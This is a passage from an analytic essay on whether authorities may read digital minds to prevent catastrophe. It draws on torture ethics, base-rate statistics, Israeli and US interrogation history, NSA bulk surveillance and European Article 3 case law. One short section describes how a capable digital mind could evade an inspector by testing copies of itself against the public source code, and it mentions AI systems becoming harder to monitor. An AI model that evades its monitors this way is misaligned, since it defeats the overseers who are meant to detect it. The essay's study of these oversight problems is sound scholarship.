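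Scheppele expects a real interrogator to have only vague information and therefore be tempted to torture someone just to find out whether there is a threat. The temptation to check would be much stronger if the interrogator could read the person's mind painlessly.

Even so, an unrealistic case can count against an absolute ban on torture, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Uwe Steinhoff uses extreme cases for this purpose. The objection that such cases are unrealistic matters once somebody wants to give officials permission to torture.

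### Why six likely assumptions are unlikely to be true together

Suppose each of the six stipulations is 80% likely and that they are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An official who was fairly confident of each point would be wrong about the emergency as a whole roughly three times in four. To be 90% sure of the whole, he would have to be more than 98% sure of each point.

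The six conditions are not independent. A man who planted a bomb very probably knows where it is, so an official who is sure of the second condition can be nearly sure of the third. If all six were always true or false together, the chance that they were all true would be 80%. But some conditions are less likely when others are true. A committed bomber is more likely than a hanger-on to know the answer, but less likely to give it. Splitting one condition into several can also lower the combined probability. At 80% each, Luban's eight conditions give about 17% for essentially the same emergency. A careful official would estimate how likely each condition is if the earlier ones are true.

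A 26% chance would not stop someone who simply weighs harms against benefits, because if a thousand lives are at stake, torture would save 260 on average. But it matters which stipulation is false. If the second or third is false, the interrogators are torturing someone who is innocent or knows nothing. If each is 80% likely to be true, the chance of that is 36%.

Mayerfeld thinks even a very small risk of torturing an innocent person is too much. He would require full certainty that the captive took part in the attack and is withholding the information, the kind of certainty he has that Helsinki is north of Athens. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is not enough for him, because courts that use this standard still imprison innocent people, even after fair trials, and a ticking bomb leaves no time for a trial. Jeff McMahan would in principle accept a well-justified belief that falls short of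 certainty.

Hardly any interrogator could meet Mayerfeld's standard, so in practice it amounts to an absolute ban. Such a ban is reasonable for torture, because a mistake does terrible harm to an innocent person, but it is hard to defend for a single painless mind reading, since judges let the police search homes on much weaker grounds. The better objection to mind reading concerns how many mistakes an authority would make and what it would do to the minds it was wrong about.

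### Ten culprits among a billion minds

Suppose that ten out of a billion digital minds are designing a weapon. The base rate, meaning the share of all minds that are guilty, is then one in a hundred million. An inspector reads every mind, catching 99% of the guilty ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent ones.

If an inspector reads a billion minds, flags about ten guilty ones, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, it will flag about a million innocent minds. Only about one flag in 100,000 will be right.

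Now suppose the authority first uses other evidence, such as suspicious orders for laboratory materials, to narrow the search to a hundred minds that include all ten culprits, so each has a one-in-ten chance of being guilty. The same inspector will again flag about ten guilty minds, but probably none of the ninety innocent ones.

| | General inspection | Targeted inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Minds the inspector reads | 1,000,000,000 | 100 |
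| Guilty minds among them | 10 | 10 |
| Guilty minds it flags, on average | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Innocent minds it flags, on average | About 1,000,000 | 0.09 |
| Chance that a flag is right | About 1 in 100,000 | About 99% |

The inspector is equally accurate in both cases. It is 990 times as likely to flag a guilty mind as an innocent one (99% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 990. Odds that start at one to nine become 110 to one, while odds that start at one to a hundred million become only about one to 100,000. Under general inspection, the inspector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent mind in a hundred million if even half its flags were to be right.

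A defender of general inspection can reply that a flag need only lead to a closer look. The first reading cuts the suspects from a billion to a million and misses almost none of the culprits. If the authority ran two more tests on the flagged minds, each as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors, only about one innocent mind would be left among the culprits. But the errors would probably be related, because a mind working on a vaccine will look suspicious the second time for the same reason as the first, and so will every copy of it.

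The authority would treat the million innocent minds it flagged the same way as the guilty ones until someone cleared them. If investigating each flagged mind took an hour, the work would occupy five hundred people for a year, and the guilty minds might finish the weapon before then. Pausing every flagged mind would be quicker, but it would mean detaining a million innocent minds to stop ten guilty ones. The authority would also have to repeat the inspection, since a mind can start designing a weapon at any time. If the errors varied randomly from day to day, daily checks would wrongly flag about three in ten innocent minds at least once within a year.

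Targeted inspection has the opposite weakness of missing any culprit who is not on the list. If the other evidence points to only nine of the ten culprits, the tenth can carry on, and one may be enough to cause the catastrophe. General inspection does not fully solve this problem. If the inspector misses 1% of culprits, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that it misses at least one of the ten.

Targeted inspection is clearly better when there is good outside evidence. If someone works out the whole design in their head, there is no such evidence. The authority can then either read everyone's mind and be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, or rely on obstacles outside the mind, such as control over the materials.

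### When almost any suspicion is enough

An authority that weighs only *expected* deaths, meaning the number of people at risk times the probability that they die, would keep reading minds even after a million false alarms. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-eight-billion chance of extinction equals one expected death. If reading a mind is less bad than one death, that chance is enough for the authority to read one.

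Every mind in the example is more suspect than that. A mind the authority knows nothing about has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of belonging to a culprit. If every culprit would succeed in killing everyone, leaving that mind unread means 80 expected deaths, so the authority may read every mind before it has evidence against any particular one.

The same reasoning permits much worse things than reading minds. A flagged mind is almost certainly innocent, but it represents about 79,000 expected deaths, so the authority could delete it, or torture it if that would help, and then do the same to the other million. Passing the inspection would not protect a mind either. The inspector misses 1% of culprits, so each mind it clears still represents about 0.8 expected deaths. If a digital life counts as much as a human one, leaving that mind alone is nearly as bad as deleting it.

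More cautious assumptions hardly change the result. If only one culprit in a thousand would succeed, a person the authority knows nothing about would still account for 0.08 expected deaths, and many people would think an 8% chance of killing someone worse than a painless mind reading. When the harm is extinction, the evidence barely matters, which is an extreme form of the slide that Scheppele saw in the American debate about torture.

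One reason to distrust this reasoning is that nobody can tell a one-in-eight-billion chance from a one-in-eight-million chance, although the second is a thousand times larger. The authority might also interrupt the thinking of someone who was about to find the cure for a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. If it acts on one of these remote possibilities, it has to consider the other too, and it has no evidence about which is more likely.

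### Can a defender rule out weak suspicions?

Someone who would read the mind in the inspection case doesn't have to accept a rule that permits all this. The simplest fix is to ignore any probability below a minimum, say one in a thousand. But if the minimum applies to each mind, the authority is not allowed to read any of the billion, even though ten of them are certainly designing weapons. If it applies to the whole population, the authority is allowed to read all of them.

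Applying the minimum to each mind is closer to how the police treat suspicion, since they need grounds to suspect a particular person, not just knowledge that someone in the city is a murderer. It is also riskier, because it can leave a known threat in place. The exact minimum would be arbitrary, like the thresholds in threshold deontology, but it could still be useful, as arbitrary speed limits are.

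A worse problem is that the people estimating the odds would be frightened. Mayerfeld quotes the legal scholars David Cole and Jules Lobel, who write that people tend to overestimate vivid dangers such as terrorist attacks and underestimate abstract, distant ones. Luban suspects that people also confuse a desire for revenge on the captive with a desire to save lives. An official who badly wants to read a mind could easily persuade himself that a one-in-a-million suspicion was one in five hundred.

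Requiring independent evidence is a better repair, because that evidence makes a flag reliable in targeted inspection. But it must be independent of whatever causes the inspector's false alarms. Suppose the authority chooses its suspects because they work on viruses, and the inspector's false alarms are mostly about minds that work on viruses. The authority would then be counting the same fact twice. The inspector might wrongly flag 10% of the innocent suspects instead of 0.1%, and a flag on a suspect who had a one-in-ten chance of being guilty before inspection would be right only slightly more than half the time.

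Permission that depends on strong evidence could also change how an agency works. *Torture in Counterterrorism* (Mialon, Mialon and Stinchcombe, 2010) mathematically models an agency that may torture only in such cases. The agency has more reason to investigate, because it may find enough evidence to permit torture if everything else fails. It also has less reason to use other methods, because it can rely on torture to stop attacks. Either effect could be larger. Mind reading would probably make an agency more tempted to neglect other methods, since no official has to watch anyone suffer.

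This makes it harder to insist that mind reading be a last resort, because an agency that has neglected its other methods will run out of them sooner. Officials are also poor judges of whether they have tried everything. The Philippine police already had the files that revealed the airline plot, and Wolfgang Daschner ordered force before his colleagues had tried what they proposed. An outside body could check, but it might not have enough time if the digital mind thinks a thousand times faster than a human. The defender should therefore require the authority to pause the mind first whenever that would stop the danger.

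Targeted inspection looks defensible if it meets all three conditions. But a defender who adopts them is no longer simply weighing harms, because someone who only weighed harms would drop any condition whenever eight billion lives might depend on doing so. The defender can say that officials make fewer disastrous mistakes when they follow fixed conditions than when they weigh the harms in each case. That is plausible, but it is also a reason not to let officials waive the conditions in an emergency.

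McMahan's view requires both that the captive is guilty and that torturing him is necessary, but Mayerfeld doubts that people keep to such conditions. He worries that people angry enough at a terrorist stop asking whether the torture does any good, and that people frightened enough accept the risk of torturing the innocent. General inspection does not even require guilt, since the authority reads everyone.

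### The risk of a permanent tyranny

A calculation that counts only the harm from the weapon leaves out the harm people could do with the inspection system. Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-reading devices could help a global totalitarian state last indefinitely. Such states are vulnerable to dissent from within, and ordinary surveillance can miss party members who carefully hide their doubts. A state that read minds could find them before they had confided in anyone. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that brain scanning might help dictatorships survive at some point in the next thousand years, but Rafferty thinks there is a high potential for this within a hundred.

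Rafferty worries even more about devices that stimulate the brain, because a state could use them to punish disloyal thoughts as they occurred, or to make such thoughts impossible. With a digital mind, the power to read may be hard to separate from the power to alter, since someone with access to the file it runs on may be able to change it.

Rafferty counts irreversible global tyranny as an existential risk, a category that covers permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. If that is right, enormous stakes no longer automatically favour inspection. For example, if permanent tyranny were half as bad as extinction, a system that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of tyranny by more than two would do more harm than good. Nobody knows how much a system would change either chance, but anyone who would act on a tiny chance of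 extinction cannot dismiss the chance of tyranny just because it is small.

A defender of inspection can answer that people may recover from tyranny but not from extinction. People have recovered from past tyrannies, but under those they could plot in private.

Rafferty expects brain reading to detect dissent “without fail”, which is doubtful given how many innocent people even a very accurate test would flag. But an inaccurate test could still be useful to a dictator, who needs much less accuracy than a decent government does. If only one in 100,000 flagged people is a plotter, the test is little use to a government that cares about the innocent, but a dictator may be content to imprison a million loyal subjects to catch ten plotters. The fear this caused might even help him.

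The original purpose of the system would not prevent this. *Promises but Also Perils*, a 2026 commentary on devices that help people who have lost their speech, argues likewise that the purpose of medical research cannot by itself determine how others later use its tools. Targeted inspection is safer in this respect. The program that reads one mind could read others, but an authority that inspects only suspects does not need standing access to everyone, so a dictator who took over would first have to build that access.

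### How well can anyone read a mind?

The 99% and 0.1% in the example are invented, and research on human brains is far less accurate. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. A stroke or the nerve disease ALS had left all four unable to speak intelligibly. Three of them imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them, while a computer decoded the signals in real time. With a vocabulary of fifty words, the computer got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of them also used, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

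These volunteers wanted the device to work and had supplied up to an hour of imagined speech to train it, in addition to earlier recordings of their attempts to speak aloud.

The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the computer decoded numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. In another test, the computer decoded more words when participants thought about something like a favourite film quotation than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. The researchers did not publish the sentences, because they could not tell whether these represented what the participants had thought.

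Better electrodes would not remove that last difficulty. To measure how often a decoder is right, researchers have to know what the person was thinking. When the thought is private, they usually have to ask, and a suspect hiding a weapon has a strong reason to lie.

The phrase “mind reading” suggests something more direct than what these devices do. According to Ienca's *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), a decoder first learns from many recordings how brains tend to represent a certain kind of content, then infers the most probable content of a new recording. Ienca compares this to translating, or to making out unfamiliar handwriting. Some decoders also use a language model to work out which words are likely. A fluent sentence from such a decoder is weak evidence that the decoder is right, because the fluency may come from the language model.

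Ienca distinguishes decoding what someone is currently thinking from using brain data to predict a trait or a risk. An inspector that found a weapon design in a mind would be decoding, while one that flagged minds likely to design a weapon would be predicting. Mistaken predictions would be harder to correct, because an innocent mind might be able to show that it contains no design but could hardly prove that it would never make one.

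Digital minds avoid some of these problems, since an authority with full access could record every step of their computation exactly. But it would still have to work out what the computation meant. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that make today's AI systems monitorable are weakening.

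A guilty mind could also practise passing the inspection. If the inspector's source code were public, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, the mind could run the inspector on copies of itself and change how it thinks until it passes. The inspector would be least reliable with the most capable minds, which the authority has most reason to fear.

It would also be hard to confirm that an inspector catches 99% of culprits. Testers would need to see it catch about 300 known culprits in a row to be 95% confident of this, and only ten exist in the example. They could ask innocent minds to act as culprits, but a mind that is only acting has much less reason to hide.

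## What happened where states allowed exceptions to the torture ban

Conditions on torture or mind reading protect people only if officials follow them. Israel and the United States both let interrogators use harsh methods on suspected terrorists, within written limits, believing this would save lives. Neither government accepted that the methods were torture, but both relied on the reasoning of the ticking-bomb case. In both countries, interrogators soon used the methods on people who did not fit that case.

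### Israel: "moderate" physical pressure

The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, interrogates Palestinians suspected of terrorism. In 1987, after a scandal over interrogators who had used force and lied about it in court, the government asked a three-man commission led by Moshe Landau, a retired Supreme Court judge, to propose rules. The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* (1987) said that interrogators should rely mainly on psychological pressure and trickery, but that if these failed, “a moderate degree of physical coercion cannot be avoided”. The commission kept the list of permitted methods secret.

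The commissioners based this permission on a broad reading of the necessity defence. They did not require an attack to be imminent, so long as it might happen at any moment. This was nearly always true in a country that faced frequent attacks, so the rule as written did not require the time pressure that ticking-bomb arguments assume.

The most common treatment was *shabeh*, in which interrogators tied a prisoner to a small chair that sloped forward, put a sack over his head, played loud music and kept him awake, often for days. They also made some prisoners crouch on their toes, and shook others so hard that their heads swung back and forth. The government called shaking a last resort for very specific cases. But *Routine Torture* (Ginbar, 1998), a study for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, quotes a UN expert who reported that Yitzhak Rabin, then prime minister, said 8,000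 people had been shaken. One prisoner, Abd al-Samad Harizat, died after interrogators shook him, and the Ministry of Justice decided not to charge them.

Human Rights Watch (1994) estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 Palestinians were interrogated each year. Ginbar estimated that by 1998 the number was 1,000 to 1,500, and that the Shin Bet tortured about 85% of them, or at least 850 people a year. The files of HaMoked, an Israeli legal aid organisation, show a similar rate. Interrogators had tortured 93 of the 109 prisoners on whom it had clear information. People who seek legal aid have probably been treated worse than average, so 85% may be too high, but even half that rate would mean more than 400 people a year. In JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners*, a government spokesman said that interrogators used physical pressure only in “very special instances”.

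One of these prisoners was Omar Ghaneimat, a 45-year-old driver whom soldiers arrested in April 1997. The state's lawyers told the Supreme Court that he belonged to an active faction of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement. His interrogation permanently damaged one of his knees and nerves in both arms. He then pleaded guilty to hiding a rifle about three years earlier, and a court sentenced him to ninety days. The official who investigated his complaint took no action against the interrogators, because they had followed the approved procedures.

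Other interrogators did break the rules, and the best evidence comes from the Israeli state itself. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined interrogations from 1988 to 1992, but a parliamentary committee kept her findings secret until 2000. *Summary of the Report of the Review regarding Interrogations* (2000) found that veteran interrogators in Gaza had broken Landau's rules deliberately and systematically, that some interrogators had lied to courts and to their own superiors, and that senior managers had failed to stop them. She also credited the Shin Bet's interrogations with solving thousands of attacks, and thought its officers were under pressure to produce quick results that the rules made difficult and sometimes impossible to get. The officers could have asked ministers to change the rules, but instead they broke them while claiming to follow them.

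For years the Supreme Court avoided ruling on the methods in general. In November 1996 it barred the Shin Bet from using force on a detainee, Muhammad Hamdan. It lifted the order a day later, after seeing classified material suggesting that he could help prevent “an awful disaster”. The judges added that they were not permitting anything illegal. They did not ask which methods the interrogators planned to use.

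### What the 1999 ruling left in place

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the Shin Bet had no legal power to shake prisoners, hold them in the painful "shabeh" position, make them crouch on their toes, or keep them awake to break them. The judges called the bans on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment "absolute". They also held that the necessity defence could not authorise force in advance, because it is meant for improvised responses to unpredictable events. But an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb could still plead necessity if charged, and the attorney general could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute.

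The ruling restrained the Shin Bet at first. Reports of torture fell, but abusive methods soon became standard again, according to B'Tselem's *Torture and Abuse in Interrogation*. In 2007 B'Tselem and HaMoked published the accounts of 73 Palestinians arrested in 2005 and early 2006. Seventeen described beatings, and fifteen said interrogators had kept them awake for more than a day. The two organisations did not claim the group was representative. They concluded that superiors approved the harshest methods beforehand under fixed instructions, a practice the court had forbidden.

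The court later rejected complaints from two men on whom the Shin Bet admitted using what it called special methods. One of them, As'ad Abu Ghosh, said that interrogators had beaten him in 2007, tied him in a painful position and threatened his family. His interrogation led them to a bomb laboratory on his roof and to other suspects, one of whom gave information that led to an explosive vest hidden in Tel Aviv. Lawfare's *Back to the ‘Ticking Bomb’ Doctrine* points out that this suspect talked sixteen days after interrogators used force on Abu Ghosh. The judges nevertheless held in 2017 that the necessity defence applied, because the danger need not be immediate.

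Firas Tbeish had been in detention for ten months when the Shin Bet used special methods on him in September 2012. Interrogators believed he knew where Hamas had hidden more than ten weapons, and that its members intended to use them in an attack. He told them about the weapons. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), Israel's High Court of Justice held that the necessity defense can apply even when an attack is days or weeks away, if the attack is certain to happen and nothing else will prevent it. Justice Isaac Amit conceded that this was not the classic ticking-bomb case.

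The judges also upheld secret guidelines under which interrogators consult their superiors before using force. The government argued that the superiors only give an opinion on whether force is necessary and do not authorise it. Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, finds this argument puzzling but accepts that consultation makes sense. Interrogators who had to decide alone would probably abuse prisoners more. That is right, and it exposes a weakness in the 1999 ruling. A security service cannot treat every emergency as a surprise, so once its officers know that necessity will excuse them, they will plan to rely on it.

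The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (PCATI, 2021) reports that people submitted more than 1,300 complaints of torture to the Ministry of Justice between 2001 and June 2021, which led to two criminal investigations and no indictments. Some may have been false or exaggerated, and the judges found inconsistencies in what both Abu Ghosh and Tbeish said. But it is hard to believe that none deserved a trial, especially after the Comptroller had caught interrogators lying.

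After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, the allegations became much worse. Middle East Eye reported that in November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture said it was “deeply concerned about reports” of a de facto state policy of organised and widespread torture. Israel disputed the allegations, and the committee had not determined whether such a policy existed, according to a correction to the BBC's *UN panel hears evidence Israel operating 'de facto policy of torture'*. The committee noted that 75 Palestinians had died in custody since the war began and asked Israel to disclose its special methods, according to Firstpost. Many of the recent allegations concern soldiers and prison guards, so the interrogation rules cannot explain all of them. But Israel still had no specific crime of torture, and officials could still plead necessity.

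### The United States: from one prisoner to several agencies

In 1994 Congress made it a crime for American officials to torture anyone abroad, but the law did not cover cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Scheppele explains that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration used this omission to define only a few practices as torture and treat all other abuse as something else.

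In a memorandum of 1 August 2002, Justice Department lawyers argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of “organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death”. They added that an interrogator who inflicted such pain might be able to plead necessity or self-defence. In a second memorandum that day, they approved ten techniques for one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader who knew of planned attacks. The techniques included slamming him against a flexible wall, shutting him in a box, keeping him awake for up to eleven days and waterboarding him, which meant pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he felt he was drowning. The lawyers warned that their advice might not apply if the facts about him changed.

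CIA interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. In 2006 the agency's own analysts acknowledged that earlier reports had wrongly described him as a senior al-Qaeda lieutenant. By then the CIA had used its "enhanced interrogation techniques" on dozens of other prisoners.

The methods also reached the armed forces. They came from a military course that prepares American troops for capture by an enemy who ignores the laws of war. In December 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved stress positions, hooding, forced nudity and the use of dogs at Guantánamo Bay. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, but a special forces unit in Afghanistan had already obtained a copy. The Senate Armed Services Committee found in 2008 that a unit in Iraq had then copied the Afghanistan unit's interrogation rules word for word, changing only the letterhead. In 2004 photographs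 from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq showed guards using nudity and dogs on prisoners, along with abuse that nobody had approved.

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation of the CIA programme. The committee counted 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39 of them, in at least 17 cases without authorisation from headquarters. At least 26 of the 119 had not met the government's own standard for detention. They included a man with an intellectual disability whom the CIA held only to put pressure on a relative. The committee also examined the 20 successes the CIA had cited most prominently, and concluded that the techniques had not produced otherwise unavailable information in any of them.

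The CIA admitted serious management failures and agreed that it had held some people wrongly. But it maintained that prisoners had provided valuable intelligence after harsh interrogation, and said nobody could know whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information. Republican members of the committee complained that its staff had interviewed none of the officials involved. The complaint is reasonable, though the staff had millions of pages of CIA records.

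Thirty-nine people is far fewer than the number in Israel, so a defender could call the CIA programme a fairly narrow exception. But the methods spread beyond the CIA, and the limits that eventually held came from outside the agency. The Justice Department withdrew the first memorandum in 2004, after journalists published it. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in US custody anywhere in the world. In 2009 President Obama restricted all agencies to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, and Congress put that restriction into law in 2015. A criminal investigation of the CIA's interrogations ended in 2012 without charges.

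### Does torture produce true information?

Torture sometimes makes people tell the truth. Abu Ghosh's information led to real explosives. The Comptroller believed that interrogators' work solved attacks, and she had no reason to flatter them, since she was accusing them of lying. But neither example shows that force was needed. Many of the prisoners the Comptroller described might have talked without it, and interrogators had other ways to question Abu Ghosh.

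Torture also makes people say false things that officials want to hear. In 2002 Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, said that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. The American government cited this claim in its case for invading Iraq. Al-Libi later retracted it, saying he had invented it to stop the abuse. In Mayerfeld's view, torture helped cause a great many deaths in this case. In 2006 President Bush claimed that harsh interrogation had yielded crucial intelligence, but Mayerfeld writes that the information that could be checked was probably worthless or had come from other methods.

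In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the fullest history of modern torture, Darius Rejali argues that torture produces poor information and damages the organisations that use it, because officers who can beat answers out of a prisoner stop learning how to investigate. Hall explains that the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara thinks pain severe enough to make a well-prepared prisoner want to talk quickly would probably send him into shock or dissociation first.

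The political scientist Ron Hassner reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2020 study of the Spanish Inquisition, whose clerks recorded what prisoners said under torture. He compared these statements with those of witnesses who had not been tortured, and found that the two often agreed about people, places and events. This is good evidence, though it would be stronger if it were certain that inquisitors never suggested the answers.

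However, Hassner's findings do not support the ticking-bomb argument. The inquisitors worked slowly, gathered testimony for months or years before torturing anyone, and used torture mostly to check what they already suspected. They also distrusted the results. Hassner concludes that quick, improvised torture by frightened officials is unlikely to work. If that is right, a state that wants reliable information from torture needs a permanent organisation with trained staff, good records and many prisoners whose statements it can compare, and torture allowed only in rare emergencies would be the least effective kind.

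### Why exceptions spread, and whether mind reading would

A state that wants to torture competently has to train people to do it. Mayerfeld thinks these people are then pushed to use torture in new situations, because they have the skill, colleagues who share it, and superiors who expect results. Failure also pushes officials to torture more people. Hall points out that if one prisoner reveals nothing about an attack they believe is coming, they will probably torture the next most likely suspect.

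A program might be able to read a digital mind with hardly any trained staff, which would remove one source of pressure but also a limit. The Comptroller found that the Shin Bet had too few interrogators and too little space for all its prisoners. An authority with enough computers would have no such backlog, and it could copy a reading program as easily as the unit in Iraq copied its rules. But an accurate reading clears an innocent suspect, whereas a torturer who hears nothing may think he has not used enough force.

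Officials can easily loosen definitions when nobody outside can object. In 1996 a Palestinian prisoner complained to the Israeli Supreme Court that interrogators were not letting him sleep. The Shin Bet replied that he had merely been waiting for interrogation without a break for sleep, and the judges accepted this. The American lawyers defined torture so narrowly that waterboarding fell outside it. A rule that allowed mind reading only for minds “designing a weapon” would depend on similar judgments. The same research can serve a weapon or a vaccine, so an official who wanted to read a mind could nearly always argue that the rule allowed it.

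The class of suspects tends to widen as well. B'Tselem (1992) interviewed 41 Palestinians about their interrogations and found that none was suspected of the kind of terrorism for which Landau had justified force. The CIA went from torturing one supposed al-Qaeda leader to torturing 39 prisoners in a few years, even though its interrogators had to watch the suffering they caused, which officials reading minds painlessly would not.

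Mind reading could also lead to other kinds of force. Interrogators used special methods on Tbeish a second time partly because a polygraph suggested he was hiding something. He later refused to take another polygraph in support of his torture complaint, and the judges counted the refusal against him.

Secrecy is harder to predict. A digital mind may never learn that someone has read it, but computers make it easier to keep records. The Comptroller thought only accurate records could reveal what happened in interrogation rooms, but in Israel the people who had to write them were themselves breaking the rules. A reading program could log every use automatically and send the log to an outside body. This would be an advantage over torture, provided the authority could not switch off the log or use another program.

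### The telephone records of nearly everyone

Torture differs from mind reading in too many ways for its history to settle how a painless, secret method of reading minds would spread. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, ran a programme that is closer to mind reading. From 2006 a secret court ordered telephone companies to give the NSA records of most calls in the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

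The law allowed the government to demand only records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's records were relevant, because analysts could not trace an unknown terrorist's contacts without a complete set. This closely resembles the argument for reading every capable mind to find the few that are guilty.

The court allowed analysts to search the records only for telephone numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Officials blamed misunderstandings of a complicated system. They may well be right, which would mean that a limit can fail without anyone intending to break it. The judges who had imposed the limit did not know for almost three years that it was being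 broken.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body with access to classified files, reported on it in January 2014. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

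Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme, and Congress ended it in 2015. The other two disagreed, partly because they thought it could still be useful. A tool that has had no success in seven years could still stop a very rare disaster. But the programme's defenders had told the public it was already stopping attacks, and nobody could test that claim while the programme was secret.

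Reading minds would reveal much more than call records do, so it might produce better results. It would also be useful for many other purposes, such as finding thieves, tax evaders or leakers, and an authority would have to keep refusing requests to use it for those purposes.

### Why search warrants have stayed within limits

Some intrusive powers have not spread in this way. Police in many countries have searched homes under warrants for centuries, and in most democracies they have not gained a general power to search everyone's home. British officials in the eighteenth century used general warrants, which named no person or place, but English judges ruled against them in the 1760s and the US Bill of Rights banned them. A state can therefore allow a serious intrusion for good reasons without losing control of it.

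Several features of house searches help explain this. An American search warrant must name the place police will search and what they are looking for, and a judge independent of the police must approve it. Residents usually find out about the search at once. If prosecutors use what the police found, the defendant can challenge the search in open court, and judges may exclude the evidence. Searching a house also takes several officers a few hours, which discourages police from searching thousands of houses without a reason.

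| Power | Who decided beforehand? | Did the person know? | What could happen afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search warrant | A judge, for a named place | Usually | A court may exclude the evidence |
| Israeli special methods after 1999 | Interrogators, after consulting superiors | Yes | More than 1,300 complaints led to no indictments |
| CIA techniques | CIA officials, on secret legal advice | Yes, but the CIA held him in secret | Prosecutors brought no charges |
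| Telephone records | A secret court, for nearly everyone at once | No | Almost nobody could object until the leak |

A judge's approval alone is not enough, since judges also approved the telephone programme. This is a problem for Dershowitz's torture warrants, because a judge who hears only from frightened officials, in secret and perhaps hours before an attack, is in a poor position to refuse. Gross's proposal that officials break the law openly and let the public judge them avoids this problem, but Israeli and American officials instead asked lawyers to tell them that what they wanted to do was legal.

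Even search warrants have spread to other uses where their usual limits were missing. In 2001 Congress gave police broader authority to search a home and tell the occupant later, and supporters presented this mainly as a tool against terrorism. In the year to September 2013, about half a percent of requests for such searches concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The police were not breaking the law, because the statute did not limit these searches to terrorism cases.

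Targeted mind reading could have most of the safeguards that have kept ordinary warrants limited. A judge could approve reading one mind for one kind of information, the authority could notify the subject afterwards, and a lawyer could challenge the evidence. General inspection could not have these safeguards, because it has no particular suspect. House searches are also limited by the time and money they take, but neither kind of mind reading would have that limit unless the law made each reading slow and expensive.

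## How absolute rights have fared before courts under pressure

In Israel and the United States, permission to use force began as limited and then spread, so a rule with no exceptions may look safer. Europe has had such a rule since 1953, when Article 3 of the European Convention came into force, and governments have repeatedly asked the Strasbourg court to relax it. The judges have never said that Article 3 has an exception, but they have changed what it requires in practice several times, most recently in November 2026, when three states said that a hostile neighbour was using migrants as a weapon against them.

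### Ireland v United Kingdom: inhuman, but not torture

In August 1971, as violence by the Irish Republican Army grew, Britain began locking up suspects in Northern Ireland without trial. Interrogators used what became known as the five techniques on fourteen of them. They made the men stand against a wall for hours, put hoods over their heads, played a loud hissing noise, and deprived them of sleep and of food and drink. Ireland complained under the European Convention on Human Rights. By the time the European Court of Human Rights ruled in January 1978, Britain had abandoned the techniques, promised never to use them again and paid the men compensation. It did not contest the breach of Article 3, and argued that the judges had nothing left to decide.

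The judges ruled anyway, finding by sixteen votes to one that the techniques were inhuman and degrading. They also held, by thirteen to four, that the techniques were not torture because they had not caused “suffering of the particular intensity and cruelty implied by the word torture”. The Commission had earlier found unanimously that they were torture.

Article 3 bans both torture and inhuman treatment, so the choice of word mattered more elsewhere. The American lawyers who defined torture narrowly in August 2002 cited the 1978 judgment in support. Since 1978, however, European judges have moved towards a broader definition. In *Selmouni v France* (1999), the Strasbourg judges said that they might in future classify as torture some acts they had once called only inhuman. The UK Supreme Court said in 2021 that the five techniques would probably count as torture today.

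### Chahal and Saadi: the danger a person poses does not count

Most later tests have concerned sending people abroad. Since *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the Court has held that a state breaches Article 3 if it sends someone to a country where he faces a real risk of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment. Lawyers call this duty *non-refoulement*. Governments have reason to seek an exception here, because somebody else would do the ill-treating and because the *Soering* judges wrote that the whole Convention involves a search for a fair balance between the community's interests and the individual's rights.

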